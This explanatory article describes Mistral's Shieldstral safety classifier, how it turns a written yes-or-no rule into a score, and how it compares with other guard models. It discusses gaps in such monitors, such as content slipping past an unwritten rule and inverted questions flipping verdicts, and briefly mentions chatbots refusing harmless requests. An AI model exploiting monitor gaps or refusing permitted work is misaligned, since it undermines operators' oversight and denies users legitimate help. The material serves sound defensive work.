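# Shieldstral: Mistral's open-weights safety classifier for text and images

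## What is Shieldstral, and what problem was it built to solve?

Shieldstral is a safety classifier, a model that reads a text, an image or both and estimates how likely the content is to match a given rule. The French company Mistral AI released it on 4 August 2026. An operator (for example, a company that runs a chatbot or a forum) writes the rule as a yes-or-no question, such as "Does this content promote physical violence?", and the model returns a score between zero and one. The operator can change the rule by changing the question, without retraining the model.

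Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues posted their technical report, *Shieldstral* (2026), to the preprint server arXiv on 28 July. It describes the model's design, training and test results. Mistral announced the model a week later in *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) and made it free to download under Apache 2.0, a licence that allows commercial use. Mistral does not appear to offer an API for Shieldstral, meaning an interface through which customers' software can call the model on Mistral's own machines, though the "public preview" label on its documentation page, *Shieldstral 1.0* (2026), might suggest one. The company's *Changelog* (2026), which tracks its hosted products, has no entry for Shieldstral up to late October, and its developer guide, *Policy-based content moderation with Shieldstral*, shows how to run the model on one's own server.

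Mistral claims that Shieldstral matches or beats open guard models up to seven times its size on text, and that it does better overall on images than any rival in the company's tests. Its average F1 score, which penalises both missed violations and false alarms, is 84.9% on text and 83.8% on images. Mistral also says the model can apply rules absent from its training and runs on a single graphics card with 16 GB of memory. The company calls the model's scores calibrated, which would mean that about 80% of the items it scores at 0.8 are real violations. Channel Insider's *Mistral Unveils Shieldstral, a 3B AI Safety Model for Custom Content Moderation* notes that the performance figures come from Mistral's own evaluations.

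A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a raw number, called a logit, for every token it could produce next; the higher the logit, the more probable the token. Shieldstral's score comes from the logits of just two tokens, "yes" and "no". A model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts. "Open weights" means that anyone can download those numbers and run the model, even if the developer keeps the training data private.

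Mistral built Shieldstral on Ministral-3-3B-Base-2512, a small general-purpose model it had released in December 2025. That model includes a Pixtral vision encoder, which converts images into a form the language model can process alongside text. The base model's documentation, *Ministral 3 3B Base 2512*, lists 3.4 billion parameters in the language model and 0.4 billion in the encoder, for a total of 3.8 billion. The "3B" in the name understates that total, which makes the headline size comparison slightly more favorable to Shieldstral. The largest rival in Mistral's tests, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-Safeguard, has 20 billion parameters, which is 6.7 times Shieldstral's size if Shieldstral is counted as 3 billion and 5.3 times if it is counted as 3.8 billion.

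In the model card, *Shieldstral 1.0 3B*, Mistral lists twelve supported languages: English, French, Spanish, German, Italian, Portuguese, Dutch, Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Arabic and Russian. It warns that reliability varies by language.

### What a guard model does

Shieldstral is a guard model, also called a guardrail model or safety classifier. Such models judge another system's inputs or outputs against safety rules.

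A guard model can check both what a user sends to a chatbot and what the chatbot writes back. It scores the user's request first, and if the score is above a threshold the operator has chosen, the operator's software can reject the request. Otherwise the chatbot writes an answer, which the guard model also scores, and the user sees the answer only if it passes. Le Monde Informatique's *Mistral dévoile un modèle ouvert pour contrôler les contenus générés par l'IA* describes both uses for Shieldstral. A small model has an advantage because every check adds waiting time. SiliconANGLE's *Mistral introduces Shieldstral to provide lightweight policy-aware moderation for AI models* (2026) makes this point about running Shieldstral beside a much larger model.

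Shieldstral produces a number but does not block anything itself. The operator decides what that number triggers, such as a refusal, a warning, or human review.

The two checks can give different results for the same conversation. In a training example from Calvi and colleagues, a user asks how to make a weapon at home and the assistant declines to help. The request looks dangerous, but the question is whether the *response* promotes physical violence, and the correct answer is no. An operator can also ask whether the assistant refused, which is useful for finding a chatbot that turns down harmless requests. Operators can also check content that doesn't involve a chatbot. SiliconANGLE gives the example of checking an advertisement for offensive material.

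### How a fixed taxonomy works

Many guard models have their rules built in. The developer draws up a taxonomy (a list or tree of harm categories), collects examples labeled with those categories, and trains the model to reproduce the labels.

Mistral's own earlier product, introduced in *Mistral Moderation API* (Mistral, 2024), works this way. It classifies text into nine categories, including violence and threats, self-harm, and personal identifying information. Mistral's documentation defines the health category as content that contains or tries to elicit detailed or tailored medical advice, and there are parallel categories for financial and legal advice. An operator whose rules happen to match this list only has to send in the text and act on the categories that come back.

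Problems arise when an operator's rules differ from the developer's list of categories. A bank has good reason to keep its chatbot from giving tailored medical advice, but a telemedicine service exists to give it. The telemedicine service can ignore the health category or raise its threshold, but it cannot change the category to permit advice on ordinary painkillers and flag advice on opioids, because the category's boundary is fixed in the model's weights.

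Even the developer is slow to change the boundaries between categories. Mistral's 2024 model had a single category for dangerous and criminal content. Mistral split it in two some sixteen months later, in March 2026, with a new model called mistral-moderation-2603. The new model also uses fixed categories, and it runs the company's hosted service, according to Mistral's *Moderation & Guardrailing*. Mistral therefore still sells a classifier with a fixed taxonomy, while offering Shieldstral's weights for free.

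### The case against the fixed list

Calvi and colleagues give two reasons for doing without a fixed taxonomy, and they are of rather different kinds.

Public datasets for training safety classifiers do not share a set of categories. Some mark each item only as safe or unsafe, while others attach several fine-grained labels. A developer who wants to train on all of them has to translate every label into one list, which can erase distinctions. Giving each training example its own question mostly solves this problem, because one dataset's "hate speech" and another's "toxicity" can become two different questions. Calvi and colleagues conclude that no "one-size-fits-all" taxonomy exists. They deliberately built two different category trees, one to generate training examples and one to generate tests. Both divide hate and harassment in defensible ways, the training tree into fifteen categories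 and the test tree into four.

This argument matters mainly to developers, though. An operator who downloads a finished classifier has no particular reason to care how many incompatible datasets it was trained on, except that more data can make it better.

The other reason is that operators need different rules. Calvi and colleagues argue that content appropriate in a tool for cybersecurity researchers could do serious harm on a mental-health support platform, yet most guard models give it the same label in both places. SiliconANGLE illustrates how fine the distinctions can be with two texts about ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. One explains how to write and deploy it, and the other analyses its behaviour so that a defender can detect it. A security firm might want its staff to see both texts, while the operator of a children's homework helper might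 allow neither, so a single label for "malware" would not suit both operators.

This seems the stronger argument, but it has limits. Operators of fixed-list models can already adapt them to context to some extent by switching categories off or setting a different threshold for each, but they can't add a category or draw a new distinction within one. The complaint about "most" guard models also doesn't apply to all of them, and others had begun work on adaptive models before Mistral. In their overview of baselines, Calvi and colleagues mark six of the ten rival models as fixed and four as adaptive, including GPT-OSS-Safeguard. *SingGuard* (2026), a June paper on another guard model, also contrasts fixed-label classifiers with a model that receives its policy at run time.

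Moving the rule out of the weights and into the request also makes the operator responsible for writing a good rule, because a policy-adaptive model checks only for what the rule covers. Under the task definition in *SingGuard*, a risk that the active policy leaves out may count as safe. The same holds for Shieldstral. In one of Mistral's test examples, the question is whether a text describes deliberate physical harm, the text describes a kidnapping, and the correct answer is "no". This works well if the operator has a second question that covers kidnapping, but if the operator forgot to write one, the text gets through.

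Mistral advises one policy per question, so checking content against several rules takes several requests. For a general safe-or-unsafe verdict, an operator can instead list several categories in the instructions and ask one broad question about all of them.

### Precision, recall and F1

A guard model can flag something innocent or miss a violation. Precision is the share of flagged items that violate the policy, and recall is the share of violating items that the model flags.

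Suppose that 100 messages include 20 violations, and that a model flags 18 messages, 15 of them rightly. Its precision is 15/18, or 83.3%. Its recall is 15/20, or 75%. Three innocent messages set off an alarm and five violations slipped through. F1 combines the two figures as their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.833 × 0.75 / (0.833 + 0.75) ≈ 0.789, or 78.9%

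The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers, which makes F1 hard to inflate. A model that flagged all 100 messages would have a recall of 100% and a precision of 20%. The ordinary average of those is 60%, but the F1 is only 33.3%. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, can also mislead. A model that never flagged anything would be 80% accurate on these messages but catch no violations.

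Before any safety training, the base model never predicted a violation on Calvi and colleagues' validation set, so its F1 was zero even though its accuracy was 37.8%. An intermediate version, whose safety training used only public datasets, reached 90.8% precision and 46.0% recall. It was usually right when it flagged something, but it missed more than half of the violations, so its F1 was 61.1%.

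F1 gives precision and recall equal weight, but an operator may care more about one than the other. The operator of a children's service, for example, will probably accept more false alarms in order to miss fewer violations. F1 also depends on the threshold, which Mistral set at 0.5 in its tests, and on how common violations are in the test material. If the invented model above, with its recall of 75% and its 3 false alarms per 80 innocent messages, screened 1,000 messages of which only 20 were violations, it would still catch 15 of them but would also flag about 37 innocent messages. Its precision would drop to about 29% and its F1 to about 42%. An operator whose traffic is mostly harmless can therefore expect more of the flagged messages to be false alarms than a benchmark full of violations would suggest.

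## How does a written rule become a safety score?

Suppose a chatbot's operator wants to catch messages that promote violence, and a user asks how to hurt someone and get away with it. The operator's software puts the message into a standard request, Shieldstral processes the request once, and a few lines of code turn the output into a score. In a nearly identical example in Mistral's developer guide, the message scores 0.986, while a question about exercises for core strength scores 0.003 against the same rule.

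### The request

The request opens with a system message, a standing instruction that never changes. In Mistral's wording, it directs the model to judge whether the document meets the requirements and to answer only "yes" or "no". A user message follows, with three labelled fields:

- Instruct sets the context and the strictness. In the violence example, it describes a strict safety moderator with a low tolerance.
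- Query asks one yes-or-no question: "Does this content promote physical violence?"
- Document holds the content to judge, which here is the user's message.

The order of these fields matters because Shieldstral's base model is a causal language model, which processes each token using earlier tokens but not later ones. The Query comes before the Document, so the question can influence how the model processes every word of the content.

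### Reading "yes" and "no"

Shieldstral then runs the request through its layers once, which is called a forward pass. This produces a logit for every token that could come next. Shieldstral needs only these logits, whereas a chatbot would choose one of the tokens, add it to the text and repeat the process until it had a full answer.

Mistral's sample code works with log-probabilities, the natural logarithms of the tokens' probabilities. It looks for "yes" and "no" among the twenty most probable tokens, accepting variants with a capital letter, a full stop or quotation marks, and computes the safety score s:

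s = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no))

Here z_yes and z_no are the log-probabilities of "yes" and "no", and exp turns each back into an ordinary probability. Suppose that z_yes is −0.22 and z_no is −1.90. The probability of "yes" is then about 0.803 and that of "no" about 0.150. The remaining 0.05 or so belongs to all the other tokens, which the formula ignores:

s = 0.803 / (0.803 + 0.150) ≈ 0.843

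Only the difference between the two values matters. Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by exp(z_yes) gives

s = 1 / (1 + exp(−(z_yes − z_no)))

In the example, the difference, or margin, is 1.68, and the second formula again gives 0.843. A margin of 0 gives a score of 0.5, a margin of 3 gives 0.953 and a margin of 7 gives 0.999. At the usual threshold of 0.5, therefore, "yes" and "no" are equally probable. The code can start from either logits or log-probabilities and get the same score, because a token's log-probability is its logit minus a constant that is the same for every token, and the constant cancels in the subtraction.

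The score can be high even when the model puts most of its probability on words other than "yes" and "no". If both log-probabilities in the example were lower by 1, the score would still be 0.843, but "yes" and "no" together would account for only 35% of the probability, so the model would most likely produce some other word. This should be rare, because the training described in *Shieldstral*, the technical report by Calvi and colleagues, rewards the model for putting all its probability on whichever of the two words is correct.

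In the extreme case where neither word is among the top twenty tokens, the version of Mistral's code for a model running on a server gives both words the same low default value. The score is then exactly 0.5, and the content passes because the code flags only scores above the threshold. An operator who wants a human to review these cases has to add that check.

### One message under three rules

In another example from Mistral's guide, a user calls someone an idiot and promises that they will get what is coming to them. Mistral asks the model three questions about this message without changing the Instruct field.

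| Query | Score | Flagged at 0.5? |
|---|---|---|
| "Does this content contain hate speech targeting a protected group?" | 0.007 | No |
| "Does this content constitute harassment or personal attacks?" | 0.998 | Yes |
| "Does this content contain threats of violence or harm?" | 0.798 | Yes |

All three rows use the same message and model weights, so the difference in scores comes entirely from the wording of the question. The scores are sensible, since the message insults one person without mentioning any group, which fits the low score for hate speech, and its threat is real but vague, which fits a lower score for threats than for harassment. The example illustrates the mechanism, but it is weak evidence of accuracy because Mistral picked it.

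Each score reflects the probability the model assigns to "yes", not the severity of the message. The score for harassment is higher than the score for threats, even though most moderators would worry more about the threat. If an operator sends the highest-scoring messages to human reviewers first, the reviewers could see many obvious insults before they reach a veiled death threat.

### What counts as a document, and what "yes" means

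The same form covers several tasks that developers have often treated separately. Mistral lists moderating prompts, responses and prompt-response pairs; detecting refusals; and filtering text and images.

To check a prompt, the operator puts only the user's message in the Document field. To check a response, the operator usually includes the prompt too and labels each part, because a reply such as "Yes, that should work" can't be judged without the question. Calvi and colleagues trained the model on seven families of labels, including bracketed names, XML-style tags and plain "Human" and "AI", and picked one at random for each example, so any consistent labelling should work. The operator enters longer conversations the same way, turn by turn.

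An image also goes in the Document field, with or without a caption. For images with text, Calvi and colleagues used three versions of the training questions: about the image alone, the text alone, or the combination, which counts as unsafe if either part is. An operator who cares only about the image should therefore write "image" in the question rather than the vaguer "content".

Mistral's sample code calls its result "unsafe_score", but that name fits only some questions. Mistral opens its announcement with three questions, and "yes" means something different in each:

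- "Does this content promote violence against a protected group?" Here "yes" means a violation.
- "Is this image safe to show to a minor?" Here "yes" means that the image is acceptable, and the operator should flag *low* scores.
- "Did the assistant refuse the request?" Here "yes" may be good or bad. A refusal is welcome if the user asked for help with a poisoning, and a nuisance if the user asked how to kill weeds.

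Calvi and colleagues deliberately trained the model on inverse questions, such as "Is this image safe from violence?" These make up about 30% of the roughly 2,000 question wordings in their image data. An operator who copies Mistral's code and then asks an inverse question like this one would block harmless images and let violent ones through.

The formula also doesn't guarantee that opposite questions get opposite answers. Within one request, the scores for "yes" and "no" add up to one. But "Is this image violent?" and "Is this image safe from violence?" are separate requests, each with its own forward pass, so an image could score 0.6 on both. The simplest approach for an operator is to phrase every rule so that "yes" means a violation. This is especially sensible for text, since Calvi and colleagues describe inverse questions only in their image data.

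### How to word a rule

Mistral advises operators to keep to one policy per query and to phrase each policy as a full question. A keyword such as "opioids" or a statement such as "No opioid advice" does not match the form used in the model's training. The telemedicine service from the previous section, which wants to permit advice on ordinary painkillers, could ask, "Does this response give advice on taking opioids?"

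Combining two policies in one query makes a high score hard to interpret. An example in Mistral's guide uses one query to check whether a chatbot's response to a user in distress fails to provide crisis resources *or* gives harmful advice. The response is good and scores 0.018, but if it had scored 0.9, the operator would not have known which policy it had violated.

Context, strictness and definitions belong in the Instruct field, which Mistral recommends keeping the same across a product. The telemedicine service might use it to explain that the users are patients, tell the moderator to be strict, and define which drugs count as opioids.

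The words "strict", "moderate" and "lenient" affect the score because of how Calvi and colleagues used them in training. They attached strict instructions to data on unsafe images and jailbreaks (attempts to trick a chatbot into breaking its rules), and lenient ones to data on dialogue and response quality. This may have taught the model to flag more borderline content when the instruction includes "strict". But Calvi and colleagues do not report how much the score changes when only that word changes, so an operator has to test both versions on the same content.

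The language of the question may also matter. When Calvi and colleagues had a language model generate training examples, they told it to keep each text in its original language but write the questions in English. An operator who moderates posts in Korean or Arabic should probably start with an English question and compare its results with those of a translated one.

To screen content with one broad question, Mistral's guide lists five categories in the Instruct field, from hate speech to the promotion of illegal activities, and uses the question "Is this content unsafe according to any of the listed categories?" A message about hiking at weekends scores 0.002. An operator could use a broad question like this as a first filter and run the specific questions only on content that it flags, but the specific questions then couldn't catch anything the broad one misses.

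### What a single score leaves out

If the operator asks one question about a whole list of rules, the classifier returns a single score, so the operator learns that the content probably breaks some rule but not which one. Asking about each rule separately solves that problem. Finding the offending passage is harder, because the score applies to all of a ten-page document even if only one sentence breaks the rule. The operator could score each paragraph separately, but some paragraphs are harmful only in the context of earlier ones.

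Some researchers now expect guard models to show the evidence for their labels. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark published in August, requires a safety label and supporting evidence for each part of an exchange: the user's prompt, the chatbot's reasoning and its final response. Shieldstral could supply the labels but not the evidence.

The score also comes without a reason, which makes decisions harder to explain to users or regulators and mistakes harder to diagnose. In Mistral's guide, a child's request for a scary story about monsters that eat people scores 0.531 on a children's education platform. That score could reflect uncertainty about how frightening the story would be, or a rule that is unclear about how frightening a story is allowed to be. The operator could fix the second problem by rewriting the rule, but can't tell from the score alone which problem caused it.

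Some guard models write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, but that reasoning may not be what produced the verdict. Na (2026), in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, had one such model rewrite its reasoning several times for the same inputs. The verdict changed in only 2.5% of comparisons for text and 7.8% for images, which suggests that the model had largely settled on its answer before it wrote anything. Na suggests using a fast model without reasoning for every check, a role Shieldstral would fit, and adding a separate explanation only when someone audits a decision.

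### Is the score calibrated?

Mistral says in its announcement that Shieldstral "returns a calibrated yes/no probability". If the scores match real frequencies and "yes" means a violation, an operator can read each score as the probability of a violation and, for example, estimate how many violations a set of unreviewed messages contains.

The technical report, *Shieldstral*, does not support this. Calvi and colleagues use "calibrated" more loosely. They say the model learned calibrated decision boundaries, meaning that it is stricter with some kinds of data than with others, and that one intermediate version was "well-calibrated to standard benchmarks", meaning roughly that it suited those benchmarks. The results they report are F1, accuracy, precision and recall.

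Those figures can't measure whether a score is calibrated, because they depend only on which side of the threshold each item falls. If a second model's margins were all exactly twice Shieldstral's, every margin would keep its sign, so at a threshold of 0.5 the two models would give identical verdicts and have identical F1 scores. But an item that scores 0.843 on Shieldstral would score 0.966 on the second model, so at most one of the two models can be calibrated.

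The training method gives some reason to expect decent calibration. Calvi and colleagues used cross-entropy loss, which penalises the model more when it gives the right answer less probability. If the right answer is "yes" for 80% of a group of similar examples, the model gets the lowest average penalty by giving "yes" a probability of 80%. But this works only for content that has a similar mix of right answers to the training data. They duplicated examples with the answer "yes" to balance the data, which pushes scores up. They also made the final model by blending the weights of three others, which does not itself minimise the penalty.

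The usual test of calibration is a reliability diagram. A researcher takes items with known labels, sorts them into bins by score, and plots each bin's average score against the share of its items that are violations. For a calibrated model, the points lie along the diagonal. If 200 items score between 0.7 and 0.9, with an average of 0.8, and 160 of them are violations, the point is on the diagonal. If only 100 are violations, the point is well below it, and the model's scores in that range are too high.

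Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |acc(b) − conf(b)|

For each bin b, n_b is the number of items, acc(b) is the share of correct verdicts, and conf(b) is the model's average confidence in its verdicts. N is the total number of items. In the example with 100 violations, the bin has a gap of 0.3 and holds a fifth of the items, so it adds 0.06, or six percentage points, to the error.

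Other developers have published such measurements. Na reports an error of 4.3% for ResponseGuard, a small guard model that also gives its verdict in a single pass. Dividing every margin by one fixed number, a correction called temperature scaling, cut the error to 1.5% without changing any verdict at the 0.5 threshold. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) compares several guard models on seven test datasets. The average error was 12.7% for Meta's Llama Guard 4, and between 11.9% and 19.8% for the three sizes of Google's ShieldGemma, an earlier model that also computes its score from "yes" and "no". Using the probability of "yes" as the score therefore does not guarantee calibration. Mistral tested Shieldstral on several of the same datasets, including ToxicChat and BeaverTails, so it already had the scores and labels needed for a reliability diagram.

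The best outside evidence on Shieldstral's scores is unfavourable. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) ran Shieldstral on random posts from the social network Bluesky. Human annotators judged 2.7% of the posts unsafe. The researchers asked Shieldstral ten questions about each post, one for each type of harm, and flagged the post if any score passed 0.5. This flagged 34% of the posts, but only 7% of the flagged posts were unsafe.

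Calibrated scores should have done better. For any single question, more than half of the posts that score above 0.5 should be violations. Combining ten questions can lower that share, because each question adds false alarms while several may catch the same violation. But even if every unsafe post broke all ten rules, the expected share would be at least one in eleven, or 9%. With a more realistic overlap, it would be far higher.

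Much of the gap may come from how rare violations are on Bluesky. Suppose a model is perfectly calibrated on test data in which half the items are violations, so a score of 0.8 means an 80% chance of a violation. If only 2.7% of items are violations, and the content is otherwise similar, the same score means about a 10% chance. The set-up may also have contributed, since Majumdar and colleagues put the full Bluesky policy in the Instruct field, while Mistral's examples use a sentence or two. The scores may still be well calibrated on chatbot conversations with short rules, but an operator shouldn't assume so.

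Calibration can also depend on the hardware. The litert-community group, which converted Mistral's model to run on phones and laptops, found that moving the same compressed version from a graphics chip to an ordinary processor changed the margin by 1.2 on average. A change of that size would lower a score of 0.84 to about 0.62 or raise it to about 0.95.

A score that is wrong as a probability can still be useful for ranking. In *Iris Content Guard*, Ovalle, Proud and colleagues (2026) computed the same yes-or-no ratio for Shieldstral and set the threshold to flag at most 5% of safe items. At that threshold, Shieldstral caught 65.7% of harmful responses and 40.4% of harmful requests. These figures depend only on how the scores rank the items, so doubling every margin would not change them.

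## How do other guard models take a policy?

Shieldstral receives one question and returns one number. Most rival models also receive a written policy with each request, including some that Mistral classes as fixed. The models differ more in how many policies they were trained on and whether they write out their reasoning before giving a verdict.

### A fixed list that operators can edit

Llama Guard 4 is Meta's 12-billion-parameter guard model for text and images. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* gives the full prompt, which lists fourteen categories, from S1 (violent crimes) to S14 (abuse of code interpreters, the tools a chatbot uses to run programs). The conversation follows, with an instruction to assess only the last message. The model writes "safe", or "unsafe" with the codes of the violated categories on a second line. Shieldstral would need fourteen requests to provide the same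 information.

An operator can change the list because it is part of the prompt, and Meta suggests rewriting the category descriptions to suit a particular use. The telemedicine service could narrow S6, which covers specialised financial, medical and legal advice, to advice on opioids. But the model may still flag advice on ordinary painkillers because, as NVIDIA's *meta / llama-guard-4-12b* explains, Meta trained it to predict labels for these particular categories. *Shieldstral* classes Llama Guard 4 as fixed. The paper's stated test is whether the developer designed the policy to be changeable at run time, and Meta's instructions suggest that Meta did, at least in part.

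A model that outputs labels can also produce scores. Microsoft's *Llama Guard 3 8B* page, which covers an earlier version of Llama Guard, describes using the first token's probability as the probability of "unsafe" and applying a threshold to it.

### Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label

Qwen3Guard, from Alibaba's Qwen team, has nine categories, one of which (jailbreaks) applies only to users' prompts. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), the main version returns a severity level and a category, and it also reports whether a chatbot's response is a refusal. A second version classifies each token as the chatbot writes it, so an operator can stop a harmful answer midway.

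The severity level can be safe, unsafe or controversial. Content is controversial if its harm depends on context or if different applications would classify it differently. An operator can treat controversial content as unsafe (the strict reading) or safe (the loose reading).

The Qwen team had few examples labelled "controversial", so it created more from disagreements between models. It split its training data in half and trained two models on the first half, varying the ratio of safe to unsafe examples so that one model leaned towards "unsafe" and the other towards "safe". Both models then labelled the second half, and the items on which they disagreed became "controversial". The team then swapped the halves and repeated the process. The label therefore marks items near the boundary of the Qwen team's policy, which aren't necessarily the ones on which two operators' policies differ.

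The choice of reading changes the scores considerably. On ToxicChat, a set of real prompts to a chatbot, the 8-billion-parameter version has an F1 of 68.9% on the strict reading and 82.8% on the loose one. On Aegis, another set of prompts, the strict reading scores higher, at 91.4% to 76.0%. The team's headline average for English prompts, 90.0%, uses whichever reading scores better on each benchmark. Using either reading on every benchmark gives an average of about 86%. Mistral's tests use the mean of the two readings, which is fairer to competing models that have only one.

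An operator could use the severity levels to apply some categories strictly and others loosely, but not to describe a new rule. But Qwen3Guard's prompt includes the text of its policy, which may be why *AdaGuard* (Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues, 2026) counts it among the models that accept policies at run time. Calvi and colleagues do not.

### ShieldGemma's yes-or-no score

Google's ShieldGemma computed its score in almost the same way as Shieldstral two years earlier. To check a user's message, the prompt in *ShieldGemma* (2024) gives the message first and then one safety principle, such as "No Hate Speech" with a one-sentence definition. It ends by asking whether the message violates the principle. The score comes from the log-probabilities of "Yes" and "No", here L_yes and L_no:

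s = (exp(L_yes / T) + α) / (exp(L_yes / T) + exp(L_no / T) + 2α)

With T = 1 and α = 0, the values Google used in its published tests, this formula is the same as Shieldstral's. T is the calibration temperature described in the previous section. A positive α pulls the score towards 0.5, most strongly when "Yes" and "No" are both improbable. In the earlier example, "Yes" had a probability of 0.803 and "No" 0.150, which gave a score of 0.843. An α of 0.1 would lower that to 0.783. If both probabilities were twenty times smaller, Shieldstral's formula would still give 0.843, while the version with α would give about 0.57, a useful warning that the model had put most of its probability on words other than "Yes" and "No".

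Shieldstral's main advance is the breadth of its training. Mistral used 54.1 million examples with many different questions. Google's team trained ShieldGemma on 10,500 selected examples, plus variants that swapped one identity group for another, using set definitions for six types of harm. ShieldGemma could already take a substitute policy, and for one benchmark Google's team replaced its own definitions with those of the dataset. Researchers disagree about whether ShieldGemma is adaptive. Calvi and colleagues say it is, while *LPG* (Li, Zhao and Xiao, 2026) puts it among the models that need retraining for a new policy.

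ShieldGemma judges whether content violates a principle, and Shieldstral can also answer questions unrelated to violations, such as whether a chatbot refused. Shieldstral also accepts images, for which Google released a separate model, ShieldGemma 2.

The order of the parts affects speed as well as accuracy. When ShieldGemma checks a user's message, the message comes before the principle, so a server could process a long message once, store the result and reuse it for all six principles. In Shieldstral's prompt, the question comes first, so the server has to process the content again for every new question.

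### A template from a search tool

Shieldstral's request looks even more like that of Qwen3-Reranker, a model that sorts search results by how well they match a query. Qwen3-Reranker takes an instruction, a query and a document, and scores the match by comparing the probabilities of answering "yes" and "no". *Qwen3 Embedding* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) described the model more than a year before Shieldstral's release.

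Qwen's and Mistral's published prompts are nearly identical. Both system messages begin "Judge whether the Document meets the requirements based on the Query", and the only difference in the rest is that Qwen refers to "the Instruct provided" and Mistral to "the Instruction provided". Both use the field names Instruct, Query and Document, in that order. The sample server code for both requests twenty log-probabilities and defaults to −10 for a missing "yes" or "no". Mistral almost certainly adapted Qwen's template, although *Shieldstral* does not cite the Qwen3 Embedding paper.

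A search tool finds documents that match a query. Shieldstral works the same way, with a rule as the query and violations as the matches, which would explain why its fixed message doesn't mention safety.

### Models that reason over a policy

OpenAI's GPT-OSS-Safeguard takes a policy and the content to judge, then writes out its reasoning and a conclusion. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) announced versions with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters. Mozilla.ai's documentation page *gpt-oss-safeguard* describes one way to run the model, in which the policy is the system message and the reply ends with "VIOLATION" or "SAFE". The policy can be a whole document with definitions and exceptions, while Shieldstral expects a question and a short instruction. The policy can also cover topics outside safety in the usual sense. OpenAI suggests that a gaming forum could look for posts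 about cheating, or a review site for fake reviews.

NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety can work with or without reasoning. It is built on Google's Gemma-3-4B and takes a prompt and, optionally, an image, a response and the operator's own policy, according to NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Model* (2026). It returns separate labels for the prompt and the response. Its ability to follow custom policies comes from an earlier model, Nemotron-Content-Safety-Reasoning-4B. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Content-Safety-Reasoning-4B Overview* recommends turning that model's reasoning off for standard categories and on for complex or novel rules. Mistral used the same split when it tested Nemotron 3.5.

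DynaGuard (Hoover and colleagues, 2025) takes a list of rules in plain language and can answer with or without reasoning. Li and colleagues tested how closely its verdicts depend on that list. For each unsafe example, they deleted only the rules it broke, which made "safe" the correct verdict. The 8-billion-parameter DynaGuard switched to "safe" in 36% of cases. Qwen3-4B, a smaller general-purpose model, switched in 64%, and in 82% when it reasoned first. Reordering the rules also cut DynaGuard's accuracy from 81.7% to 74.2%.

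Li and colleagues were promoting a rival model, but the deletion test is good because it shows that a model can receive a policy and still judge largely by what it learned to consider harmful. Shieldstral would make the same mistake if it answered "yes" to a question about hate speech because the content was violent. Mistral designed much of the training data to prevent this.

### What reasoning buys and what it costs

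A reasoning model can break an unfamiliar rule into familiar parts. For the gaming forum, it could first check whether a post describes a cheat, then whether the post encourages people to use it, and then whether the policy makes an exception for bug reports. Calvi and colleagues give this as one reason GPT-OSS-Safeguard beats Shieldstral on new rules. Shieldstral has to apply the whole rule in one forward pass, unless the operator splits it into several questions and combines the scores.

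Written reasoning may also show that the model misunderstood an exception, which the operator can then rewrite. But Na's results suggest that the verdict does not always come from the written reasoning.

Reasoning makes a guard model slower, because each token of reasoning takes another forward pass. Kazemi Rad and colleagues measured the slowdown on four A100 graphics cards while developing their own model, AdaGuard. The F1 scores below are for policies they kept out of AdaGuard's training.

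| Model and setting | Average time (seconds) | Tokens written | F1 on held-out policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 9B | 1.3 | 1 | 71.2% |
| DynaGuard 8B, no reasoning | 2.3 | 58 | 79.6% |
| DynaGuard 8B, reasoning | 6.7 | 151 | 79.4% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard 20B, low effort | 8.1 | 199 | 86.7% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard 20B, medium effort | 22.1 | 570 | 86.6% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard 20B, high effort | 63.0 | 1,600 | 77.7% |
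| AdaGuard, no reasoning | 2.6 | 116 | 86.6% |
| AdaGuard, reasoning when needed | 7.5 | 669 | 88.2% |
| AdaGuard, always reasoning | 11.6 | 1,069 | 88.2% |

More reasoning did not reliably improve the verdicts. It made almost no difference to DynaGuard and added 1.6 points to AdaGuard. GPT-OSS-Safeguard did worst at high reasoning effort, the setting Mistral used when comparing it with Shieldstral. These results suggest that much of the extra computation is wasted, but they come from one team's test set, and that team built one of the competitors.

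AdaGuard takes a list of rules and returns "violation" or "compliance" for each. To save time, it writes out reasoning only for the rules it predicts will be hard to apply. Kazemi Rad and colleagues first labelled each pair of content and rule as easy or hard, based on how often three other models agreed on the verdict. In a second stage of training, they compared AdaGuard's verdicts with and without reasoning. They rewarded the model most when reasoning corrected a wrong verdict and penalized it most when reasoning made a correct verdict wrong. On the held-out policies, AdaGuard matched the results of reasoning about every rule and took about a third less time.

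Li and colleagues tried another compromise with LPG, a model that reasons in ten internal vectors instead of words, then writes a short verdict with the numbers of the violated rules. It ran about eleven times as fast as a model of similar size that reasoned in text, but an operator can't read its reasoning and sees only which rules it applied.

Shieldstral answers with a single token, which is quick and comes with a score. If an operator gets too many false alarms, raising the threshold may be enough, whereas with a model that returns only a verdict, the operator has to rewrite the policy. The speed advantage shrinks as the number of rules grows. Checking twenty rules takes twenty Shieldstral requests, while AdaGuard or GPT-OSS-Safeguard can consider several rules in one request. *RePolicy* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a guard for AI agents, trained to select the relevant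 policies from a large library and then apply them. Removing the selection step lowered its average F1 from 88.2% to 85.8%. Shieldstral has no such step, so the operator's software has to choose which questions to ask.

Many operators will probably want both kinds of model. OpenAI acknowledges that GPT-OSS-Safeguard is too slow and expensive to run on all of a large platform's content, and that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform it. In its own products, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to find content in sensitive areas such as biology and self-harm, and passes only that content to a reasoning model. Even with this filtering, safety reasoning has used up to 16% of total compute in some recent launches. An operator who used Shieldstral as the fast first stage would need a low threshold for flagging content, so that few violations are missed before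 the slower check.

The table below sets the designs side by side, with sizes in billions of parameters.

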